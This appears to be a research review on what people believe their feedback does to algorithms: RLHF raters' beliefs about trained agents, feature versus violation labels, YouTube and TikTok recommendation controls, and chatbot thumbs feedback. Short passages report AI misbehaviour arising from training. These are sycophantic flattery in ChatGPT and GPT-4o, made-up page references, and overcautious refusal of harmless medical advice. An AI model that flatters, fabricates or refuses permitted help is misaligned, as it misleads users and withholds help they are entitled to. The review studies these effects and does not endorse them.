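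Neither the experiment nor the survey tested whether people's strategies worked. The researchers supplied the beliefs in the experiment, and Cen and colleagues did not examine how accurately people understand real algorithms. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) analyses people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an automated system but misjudge how much weight it gives to each feature. They put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can leave the firm that runs the system worse or better off than if they had understood it and responded optimally. User studies supported the assumption that people respond in these biased ways.

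### Beliefs about what the model will be able to do

A rater may also have to guess how well the model will perform after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater comparing two video clips may prefer the cliff road because the car in the clip drives it perfectly. If the trained car is less skilful, that label could lead it to take the cliff road and drive off.

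The usual models of preference leave out the rater's guess about how the agent will act next. One assumes that raters add up the good and bad things that happen in each clip. Another assumes that they judge each action by how good it would be if the agent behaved perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but score each clip by the total advantage of its actions, calculated as if the agent will go on to act as the rater expects rather than perfectly.

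A rater's belief about how the trained agent will act can change the label. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a situation where the agent gains 1 if it acts well and loses 1 if it doesn't. A rater who expects the agent to act well 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained agent acts well only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the rater has taught the agent to choose the worse action. A rater who makes the opposite mistake, expecting 40% from an agent that will manage 80%, chooses the safe action and gives up an expected gain of 0.6.

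Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained agent that labelling a given set of pairs can produce. With unlimited error-free labels and an agent that can learn anything, raters should assume perfect behaviour. With limited data or a limited agent, the ideal belief may be more modest. Raters would have trouble aiming for this belief because it depends on how the training works and what the agent can learn. Dandekar and colleagues accept that forming it may require knowledge no real rater has.

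They also prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by an amount δ. The resulting label can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse by up to δ each time it reaches that situation. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, the total loss is at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ).

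With an error of 2, the agent loses at most 20 when γ is 0.9 and at most 200 when γ is 0.99. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and an agent that obeys every label exactly, so it doesn't directly cover language models. But it shows that errors matter more in long tasks, where the agent can repeat a bad choice many times.

### Testing the ideal belief

To test the theory in simulation, Dandekar and colleagues used a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs worth −200 each. The trained agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated rater had a belief about how often this would happen. The table shows the average return of the trained agent for each combination, where higher is better.

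| Random moves the rater expected | Agent never moves at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the 10% column, a rater who expected no random moves did better than one who expected the correct 10%. For an agent that moved at random half the time, a rater who expected 10% random moves did worse than one who expected none, even though 10% is closer to the truth.

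Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of overestimating an agent, which then learns to walk too close to the cliffs. In this table, however, underestimating a capable agent does more harm. A rater who expects 50% random moves from a perfectly reliable agent reduces its return by 4.45 points, while a rater who expects perfection from the least reliable agent reduces its return by only 1.09. Which error is worse depends on how bad accidents are, and in real driving they may be much worse than a slow journey.

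The researchers then tested whether people's beliefs affect their labels. They told all participants that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in one clip of each pair it drove faster and left less room for error.

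People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This effect size means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had watched no video, so the study doesn't show whether the good driving, the crash or both changed people's labels.

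The result is also less secure than it looks from the p-value alone. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers then randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have affected who was confident, and if so, comparing the remaining answers between groups would not be fair.

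It is also unclear which belief the videos changed. Participants' later written comments suggested that those who had seen the crash thought less of the car's driving. But the theory concerns beliefs about how the car will drive after training, and nobody asked participants what they expected the car to learn from their choices. The crash might just have reminded them that cars are dangerous.

Annotators of chatbot answers may face a similar problem. An annotator who rewards an answer for giving exact page references may assume that the trained model will find real ones. If it can't, it may learn from the label to make them up. Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell raters about a model's known limitations, or regularly show them how its latest version behaves. Developers would have to choose these examples carefully because, as the crash video shows, a single unrepresentative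 example might make raters' beliefs less accurate.

### Asking about features and judging violations

Developers can change labels without mentioning training, by asking a different question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) examined a common shortcut in building systems that enforce rules in *Judging facts, judging norms*. For example, a school might forbid meals high in sugar. Developers ask people which meals are high in sugar and let software apply the rule, instead of asking which meals break it.

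The two methods should give the same answer. To check, the researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a policy for online comments, each of which prohibited three features. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule, and 20 people judged each item by each method. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of the three features. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

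People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The first method counted any one of three ticks as a violation, which could inflate its total. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because people judging violations were also less likely to say that the feature itself was present for 11 of the 12 features.

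Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the answers differed only because people who saw the rule knew more about the situation. A skirt that looks short for an office, for example, can look ordinary at a party. They told another group what the judgment was about, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, but still asked only about features. This group's answers still differed from direct judgments of the rule. In further checks, neither judging the violation before or after the features nor asking about compliance instead of violation made a clear difference.

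Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was broken give others the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly declaring a violation could harm someone, while wrongly calling a meal sugary is only a mistake about the meal. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, people adjust their labels to the consequences they imagine, even when the items are photographs and the rules are invented.

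### From feature labels to a harsher model

Suppose a school wants to check 1,000 meals automatically, of which 300 clearly break its sugar rule, 500 clearly follow it, and 200 are borderline. For each borderline meal, 60% of people say it is high in sugar, but only 40% say it breaks the rule. The developer trains a model on the majority answer to whether each meal is high in sugar, and the model learns to reproduce that answer perfectly.

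The model flags 500 meals, but most people would call only 300 of them violations, so two in five of its flags are wrong by human judgment. Testing the model on more answers to the sugar question won't reveal these errors, because it will score 100%. More labels of the same kind won't help either, because the errors aren't random.

Balagopalan and colleagues found the same tendency in real training. In all four settings, models trained on feature labels predicted people's judgments of violations less accurately, and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For online comments, switching to labels from the right question improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

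A developer might try to compensate by requiring a larger majority before the system counts a feature as present. In the invented example, a threshold of 70% would remove all the false accusations. But in the real data, the gap persisted across a range of plausible thresholds, and its size varied by rule. To find the right correction, the developer would still have to ask some people about violations.

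The same thing could happen with chatbot feedback. Suppose annotators mark whether answers contain medical advice, and the developer later uses those labels to penalise such answers. An annotator might reasonably tick the box for an answer that tells someone with a cold to drink plenty of water, without thinking that a chatbot should refuse to say so. The label is accurate, but training on it could make the model too cautious. The annotator could not have foreseen this, because nothing in the question suggested a penalty.

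Under Coyne's evidence model, annotators report what they see and leave the consequences to the designers. But Balagopalan and colleagues show that designers can't assume people who recognise a feature would also want to penalise it. They recommend that developers disclose the question annotators were asked and test a model on the kind of judgments it will have to make. For the chatbot, developers would also ask annotators whether the model should avoid the answer about the cold.

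## Recommender users: what they think their clicks do and what audits measured

Cen and colleagues' music player ignored everything its users did, so listeners' beliefs about what a like would do could never turn out right. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the posts in a Facebook feed or the next video on TikTok, do respond to what users do. For more than a decade, researchers have asked people what they think their actions do on these systems. Other researchers have measured the effects, so users' beliefs can be compared with those measurements.

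### How people explain their feeds

Companies reveal little about how their feeds work, so users develop folk theories, which are informal beliefs about what the algorithm does and why. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues point out in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018) that people judge these theories by their usefulness, so a false theory is good enough for someone if it helps them reach the right audience.

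Some users have no theory of how their feed is chosen because they don't know that posts are filtered out. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users from the area around Champaign, Illinois, all but one of whom used the site at least once a day. The interviews took place in 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers asked whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's news feed. Facebook hid many such posts, but 25 of the 40 participants believed that they saw everything their friends shared. If they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

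The researchers then showed participants their own feed beside a list of everything their friends had posted, with the hidden posts marked. Those who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and angry. Participants had often assumed that friends whose posts never appeared had chosen to exclude them. By the end of the session, most were satisfied with what Facebook showed them. In follow-up emails two to six months later, participants reported using the site more actively and feeling more in control of it. The researchers did not test whether the participants' new habits had the intended effects.

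Twelve of the 15 people who already knew about the filter had noticed that they saw some friends much more often than others. People can learn from such comparisons that an algorithm exists without learning how it works. Eslami and colleagues cite users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures, when in fact the pictures kept appearing because they were popular with other users. The Pew Research Center reports in *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* that about half of US adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appear and others don't.

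Eslami's team described ten folk theories in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), based on interviews with 40 Facebook users. One, the Global Popularity Theory, was that likes and comments largely determine whether a post appears. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) reports similar beliefs, along with beliefs about users' own watch history, searches and subscriptions. Interviews reach few people, so for *What's the Folk Theory?* (2017), French and Hancock collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds from 3,375 people and used later surveys to group the metaphors into underlying theories.

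DeVito and colleagues studied how users form these theories. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 who posted on Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The interviewers wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, and the participant arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform chose an audience for their posts. Participants drew on outside sources as well as what they had seen on the platform, and most combined several pieces of information. Some theories changed more easily than others. When participants asked whether their ideas were right, the interviewers said they didn't know.

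People also act on these theories while they browse. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin (China's TikTok). These users often clicked on a post or quickly skipped it because they expected the algorithm to notice, whereas engineers usually treat clicks and skips as natural behaviour that reveals a preference. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. Users chose it particularly when they wanted more variety, and used buttons such as "Not interested" more to get rid of inappropriate posts or make the feed more relevant.

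### Scoring people's predictions

Studies of folk theories seldom check whether the theories are correct. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) did so in an experiment with 1,250 people, reported in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. Each participant saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of the ranking. They then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

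Participants predicted well when the algorithm used a concept they already knew, the concept was a single idea, and the algorithm applied it as they would. When any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to guessing. The complexity of the software mattered much less. Participants could predict a large language model that ranked posts by a familiar idea, but they failed with some algorithms that only counted words.

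Commercial feeds probably don't meet the single-idea condition, since most combine likes, shares, comments, viewing time and the age of a post. A reward model trained on thousands of people's comparisons may not meet it either, for the same reason. Popowski and colleagues' participants predicted a fixed ranking and gave no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can foresee how a click will change what the feed shows next.

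### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

YouTube offers several ways to reject a video. Users can click "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or delete the video from their watch history. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a large experiment on these controls, *Does this button work?*

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. Five groups saw the same "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube's videos. In four of these groups, clicking it secretly triggered one of YouTube's own controls, a different one for each group. In the fifth, a control group, clicking it sent YouTube nothing. The sixth group had no extra button, which let the researchers measure whether a visible button led people to give more feedback.

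The experiment needed a control group because people reject videos they are tired of seeing, and their feeds might change anyway as they move on to other things. Since people in the control group had also tried to reject videos, the difference between the groups shows how YouTube responded to the message.

Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers shared data on 567,880,195 recommendations. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each and 30,314 in total. The researchers paired each rejected video with later recommendations to the same person, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to the rejected video. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a machine learning model trained to recognise similar videos estimated similarity for the rest of the 163 million pairs that had enough data to analyse.

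The published results come from the pairs that people judged. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, deleting a video from the history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

These are relative reductions. Tubefilter (2022) reports a bad recommendation rate of 39% in the control group, 35% for "Dislike" and "Not interested", and 28% for deleting videos from the history. Tubefilter describes these as shares of participants, but Mozilla's method counts pairs of videos. A fall from 39% to 28% is a relative reduction of about 28%, which matches the published 29% apart from rounding. By the same arithmetic, "Don't recommend channel" must have reduced the rate to about 22%.

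For most of the study, the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of estimated risk, so the assistants saw far more similar videos than they would have in a random sample. The 39% is therefore not the share of videos on a typical page that resembled something the user had rejected.

That choice could also make the buttons look weaker than they were. For example, a button might cut the number of similar videos from 100 to 50 in every 1,000 recommendations. If the assistants judged all the similar videos but only one in nine of the others, they would find 100 bad recommendations among 200 pairs (50%) without the button and 50 among about 156 (32%) with it. The button would seem to prevent 36% of bad recommendations when it really prevented half of them. The size of any such error in Mozilla's figures depends on how the researchers sampled each group.

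Mozilla acknowledges that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. A person may also reject a guitar video and then watch three more, which makes further guitar videos a reasonable recommendation. But this should happen about equally often in every group, so it can't explain the differences between them.

### What Mozilla's volunteers believed, and YouTube's answer

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had downloaded the extension and interviewed five of them. In *'Nothing changed'*, 39.3% of those who had used YouTube's controls said their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% said they had seen a change, and 23.0% gave a mixed account. The respondents had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they were probably less satisfied than most users.

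Some of the mixed accounts describe large effects. One person had been trying to get rid of music theory videos, and the videos' share of the home page fell from half to perhaps a sixth. That two-thirds drop is larger than any button achieved in Mozilla's experiment, but the person still felt that the system had kept a record of the interest and only "lowered" its priority. People who expect a topic to disappear can be disappointed by a change that a researcher would consider substantial.

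Many users tried to train the algorithm by changing what they watched. Respondents mentioned 224 times that they avoided or ignored videos. Some avoided subjects they liked because they expected YouTube to recommend too many similar videos, and a few avoided even hovering over a video they didn't want. Others logged out or switched to another device to watch something without affecting their feed.

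YouTube rejected the study's premise. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. 9to5Google also quotes the company's complaint that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems actually work. Lodewick (2022), in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*, quotes YouTube's help page, which offered users ways to "influence" their recommendations.

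The reply is a fair criticism of Mozilla's standard for success, but it also supports the finding about users. Someone who clicks "Not interested" on a cryptocurrency video may mean that video, that channel or cryptocurrency in general, and can't tell from the button which of these YouTube will assume. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls*, a usability review done with Mozilla, found it unclear what choices YouTube gave its users.

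### Automated accounts and a different winner

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) describes an experiment on the same buttons with a very different result from Mozilla's. In August 2022, a few weeks after Mozilla stopped collecting data, the researchers ran 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as atheist criticism of religion or the American political right, then repeated a single method of rejecting the topic 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten home page recommendations before and after.

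The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. Those who had used a button to try to stop unwanted recommendations rated how well it worked from 1 to 5. The table shows these ratings beside the results of the two experiments.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Users' average rating, out of 5 |
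|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.10 |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.76 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.42 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations | 2.52 |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's experiment and the most effective in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues' automated accounts clicked it up to 40 times on a single topic and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and kept watching YouTube. Mozilla also counted sidebar recommendations, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any method, probably because the sidebar depends mostly on the video that is playing.

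The automated experiment was small, with five accounts and 50 recommendations for each combination of topic and method. The drop in the share of far-right videos from 18% to zero after using "Not interested" was a drop of only nine recommendations. But the button produced a significant fall for all four topics, while accounts that only refreshed the page saw no significant change. The 88% is therefore good evidence of what persistent clicking could do in 2022, and Mozilla's 11% is a better guide to what ordinary users got from occasional clicks.

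Users' ratings follow Mozilla's order almost exactly. Liu and colleagues consider the high rating for "Don't recommend channel" a mistake, since "Not interested" removed more of the topic in their test. But users may have been judging whether the button blocked the channel, as its label says. After the test accounts used it, rejected channels supplied at most 2% of home page recommendations, and nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels. Some of Mozilla's respondents noticed the same pattern, reporting that the channel vanished and similar videos from other channels replaced it.

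Many people didn't know the stronger controls existed, so they couldn't have formed beliefs about them. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 44% of American adult users didn't know about "Not interested" and roughly 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about "Dislike", which users rated lowest.

### TikTok in 2026

TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch each video, so it is a good place to test whether skipping works. To test skipping and the "Not interested" button, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok while it watched videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. These clones started with identical histories, so any later difference between them came from what the researchers did next or from chance.

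In a test with cooking videos, cloned accounts that kept watching them got 61 cooking videos in every 200 recommendations. Clones that skipped them got 32, or 47.5% fewer. Clones that watched each one and then marked it "Not interested" got nine or ten, or 84.4% fewer, about as many as accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In fifteen longer runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not interested" button worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

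The researchers then had some clones go back to watching the topic, while their twins kept rejecting it. The topic made a significant comeback in 11 of the 15 runs among accounts that had skipped it, but in only five among those that had used the button. Using the button therefore seems to have a more lasting effect, but it may be hard to find because TikTok places it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

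Positive feedback also changes what TikTok recommends. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a program that pushed an account's feed toward a chosen topic or mood by liking videos that matched it.

Regulators now require audits too, but these provide less information about the size of any effect. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines reports that the accounting firm EY prepared under the European Union's Digital Services Act. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options and concluded that the options influenced the system. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed only that users could easily reach and change the option.

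Mozilla's percentages describe YouTube in the first half of 2022 and may be out of date. Kaplan and colleagues tested a different platform with automated accounts, so their results can't confirm or update Mozilla's. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) warns that audits of this kind are often hard to reproduce and that their results may hold only briefly, because companies can change an algorithm at any time. Across platforms and years, rejecting videos has consistently reduced similar recommendations, often without eliminating them. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how persistently the user rejects such videos and what else the user watches.

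### Where users were right and wrong

Most users expect that rejecting a recommendation will reduce similar ones, and the experiments support them. People who skip videos to teach the algorithm are also right, at least on TikTok. The 39.3% who told Mozilla that nothing had changed were probably wrong if they meant that the buttons have no effect. Mozilla nevertheless writes "They're right" about these users on its website, just above its own figures for how many unwanted recommendations each button prevented.

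Users may still have described their experience accurately. Suppose someone gets about ten unwanted recommendations a week, and the number varies by two or three from week to week. A button that prevents 11% of them lowers the average to about nine. That person would need months of careful counting to notice the difference. Users were also right that most unwanted videos got through, since even the best control in Mozilla's experiment failed to block 57% of them.

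Users' beliefs about how long a click's effect lasts are harder to judge. Among Mozilla's respondents with mixed experiences, 23.7% said that unwanted videos gradually returned. One complained that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long." Mozilla gives the example of a user who deleted a video about a grandmother's diet of cookie dough from their history and got dozens of similar medical stories over the next three months. But one person's feed, with nothing to compare it to, can't show that the deletion's effect wore off. The user may have kept watching such videos, or the deletion may never have had much effect.

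In Kaplan and colleagues' study, a topic returned after the accounts started watching it again. Neither Kaplan's team nor Liu's left an account alone for months to see whether a rejected topic would come back by itself. Users who blame the algorithm's memory could be right, or they could be overlooking their own viewing. Some of Mozilla's respondents blamed themselves for clicking on something tempting.

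All these beliefs were recorded after people had tried the controls. Mozilla invited people to take its survey when they downloaded the extension, so their answers concern earlier attempts to control YouTube, not the experiment's effect on their own feeds. Liu and colleagues likewise asked for ratings from people who had already used the buttons. In a stricter test, users would predict how many unwanted videos they would see in the next week and then click the button, and researchers would compare the prediction with the result.

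### Why a shared model is harder to learn from

A personal feed gives users a fairly good chance to learn what their clicks do. Their actions change their own recommendations, often within a single session, and they can recognise the result. Someone who marks cooking videos "Not interested" only has to notice whether fewer appear. If nothing changes, they can try another button the same evening.

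Annotators who compare chatbot answers have none of these advantages. They may wait months for an updated model, and one person's labels barely change it. Suppose an annotator supplies 500 of 100,000 comparisons, and the full set raises the share of the model's answers that contain a warning from 10% to 50%. If every comparison contributes equally, the rate without those 500 would be 49.8%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, someone would have to read nearly a million answers from a model trained with the 500 labels and as many from a model trained without them.

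Annotators don't have a version of the model trained without their labels to compare against. Kaplan and colleagues could measure the effect of a click because they had built a second account with the same history, and a developer could make a similar comparison by retraining the model without a group of labels. Feed users don't have a second account either, but large changes in their own recommendations can partly make up for that.

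## Interviews and surveys of chatbot users and paid annotators

Chatbot users and annotators have no personal feed to watch for changes, so their beliefs about what a label does must come from other sources, such as a company's help page, an employer's instructions or other people's guesses.

Those beliefs can be about a label's purpose or its effect. The purpose is the label's intended use, such as training a chatbot or checking the quality of a finished one. The effect is how the label changes the model. An employer can explain the purpose in a sentence, but may not know the effect even after training.

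### A vote or a report?

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 American eBay users while they tried a prototype feedback form for the site's AI features. Each participant watched a clip of one feature and imagined a problem with it, such as a biased or inaccurate answer. They then showed the interviewer how they would report it to eBay, thinking aloud.

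Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to report an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious or looked like a technical fault, some first searched the menus for another way to report it. They were especially likely to do this if they thought the buttons only counted votes and didn't realize that clicking one opened a form for describing the problem. Some wanted to tell the chatbot directly. If users of other products do the same, a developer who trains on thumbs-down clicks will get many complaints about irrelevant answers and too few about harmful ones.

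Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the answer on the screen or to the whole feature. A person who dislikes having an AI assistant on a shopping site might therefore give a thumbs-down to a good answer.

The interviews had only 13 participants, so they can show that these misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. Five of the 13 used eBay's AI features less than once a year. Some of them immediately realized that feedback could help train a model, while others doubted that anyone at the company would read it.

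Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Most of the products gave no indication of what would happen to the feedback, including whether it would change the model for everyone or only adjust one user's recommendations. When there was an explanation, it usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and in some products the vote had already been submitted by then.

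An earlier, larger survey, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), covered 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down at least once, and more than three quarters felt confident that they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT and give feedback on them. But of the 152 who had sent written comments, 47.4% neither agreed nor disagreed that their reasons for doing so had been addressed, and only 11.2% had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

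The people who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or improve how ChatGPT handled their own tasks. Social and ethical concerns were the least common listed motive, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT and had run a competition for such reports. These users were early adopters, and 41% of all respondents had already used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. Today's users, a much larger group, may well know less about what happens to their feedback.

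### My chatbot or everyone's?

Users may know that a company trains on their data without knowing whose chatbot the training will change. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant read about four of nine privacy controls and imagined a new chatbot offering them. They rated how each control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel, and explained their answers. One control let users decide whether the company could train its model on their conversations.

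Participants broadly understood that training meant using their data to improve AI models, but they were unsure of the consequences. One couldn't tell whether the information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Another feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions. Many chatbots also have a memory feature that carries details between a user's conversations, which may make it harder to see that training changes a model everyone shares.

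People felt less protected by the option to refuse training than by any other control. The odds of a higher protection rating were a quarter of those for an option to delete conversations. Kwesi and colleagues explain that the option alerted many people to a use of their data they hadn't considered, and that they then doubted whether opting out would work. A brief disclosure can evidently worry people without helping them understand what training does.

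Careless reading probably doesn't explain the confusion. After each description, participants had to pick the correct definition of the control, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. But Kwesi and colleagues don't report how many participants were unsure whose chatbot the training would change. They also asked about conversations in general, not ratings, and people might have clearer ideas about a rating button, which they press on purpose.

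### What companies say about a thumbs click

Some of these beliefs can be checked against the table, which shows what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were telling ordinary users in August 2026.

| Company | What it may collect with a thumbs click | What it may do with it | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | The entire conversation | Train its models | No period given for feedback |
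| Anthropic (Claude) | The entire conversation, including the user's custom styles | Analyse its services, do research, study user behaviour and train its models | Up to 5 years |
| Google (Gemini, with activity saving off) | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files | Have people review it, and improve its products and machine learning | Up to 3 years |

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's privacy settings. OpenAI warns in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on a conversation the user has rated, even if that user has opted out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* makes a similar exception for people who have turned off the setting that saves their activity. Anthropic sets out its terms in *Is my data used for model training?* and *How do you use personal data in model training?*, the second of which lists thumbs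 feedback separately from the user's general permission to train. Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but it again makes an exception for conversations rated with the thumbs buttons. The owner of a business account can switch the buttons off.

The eBay users who saw the thumbs as only a vote would therefore be wrong about these chatbots. The companies also partly answer the participant who wondered whose chatbot the training would change. OpenAI tells users that training on their content improves its models' general capabilities. In *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers its notebook tool, Google promises to use feedback to improve the product "for everyone".

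Some users don't find these explanations. In *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user asked how such simple feedback could help train a model. Someone replied that OpenAI does not directly train on it and that the buttons are there to make customers feel heard. OpenAI's help page and its account of the GPT-4o update both contradict this. In another thread, *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, the user o.auth had turned training off and worried that the presence of the buttons meant OpenAI was using the data anyway. The buttons alone don't mean this, but clicking one would let OpenAI train on that conversation.

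The companies explain what feedback is for but say almost nothing about its effect on the model. A user who gives a thumbs-down to a long answer about back pain can learn that the conversation may help train a model, but not whether the model is likely to become briefer, more cautious or neither.

Even academics who study training on human feedback have to guess how a company will use a user's choice. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, and they "presume" that OpenAI will use the choice to train a future reward model.

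### How users explain a flattering chatbot

Users also form theories about why a chatbot behaves as it does, and some of these theories involve ratings. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts, dated July to December 2025, and 140,416 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They searched for 73 words related to flattery and agreement, discarded irrelevant material as they read, and grouped what people said into themes.

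Some users blamed ChatGPT's flattery on the human raters who help train it. They thought raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Others thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it, and one of them pointed to an instruction that OpenAI had reportedly given GPT-4o to match the user's tone. A third group blamed users. One person in this group thought that everyone shapes ChatGPT by how they talk to it, and that their own taste for affirmation was part of the reason other people got flattering answers.

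A user's reasons for using the thumbs buttons depend on which theory they believe. If OpenAI wants a flattering chatbot, a thumbs-down will achieve little. If users shape the model together, a thumbs-down counts, but only as one click among those of a vast number of people. A user who blames paid raters may think the buttons have nothing to do with the flattery.

The theories can all be partly true, because a company decides whose ratings to use and how much weight to give them. OpenAI said that ratings from ordinary users contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which supports the third theory for that model. The Reddit discussions took place later and often concerned newer models, and Noshin and colleagues did not try to establish which theory was correct.

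It is also unclear how widespread each theory is. A keyword count estimated that about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback as the cause, or roughly 70 posts and comments if the percentage refers to the whole collection. There is no estimate for the other two theories. More importantly, these users were explaining behaviour they had already seen. A user who can explain afterwards why ratings made a chatbot flattering might not have expected it when giving the ratings.

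### Annotators who work for "the client"

Paid annotators usually know that they are helping to build an AI system, but many don't know whose. Josh Dzieza described one such project in a report for The Verge and New York Magazine. A worker called Katya joined hundreds of others writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made those answers ideal. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and did not tell her the project's purpose. An excerpt in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) shows that workers also couldn't find out how long the tasks would last, and one wanted to know whether it was safe to go to sleep.

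Dzieza told Hawaiʻi Public Radio in 2023 that companies give each project a code name and tell workers not to discuss it, even with colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes unnamed clients as very common. It cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation into gig workers in Africa who had unknowingly helped the United States military.

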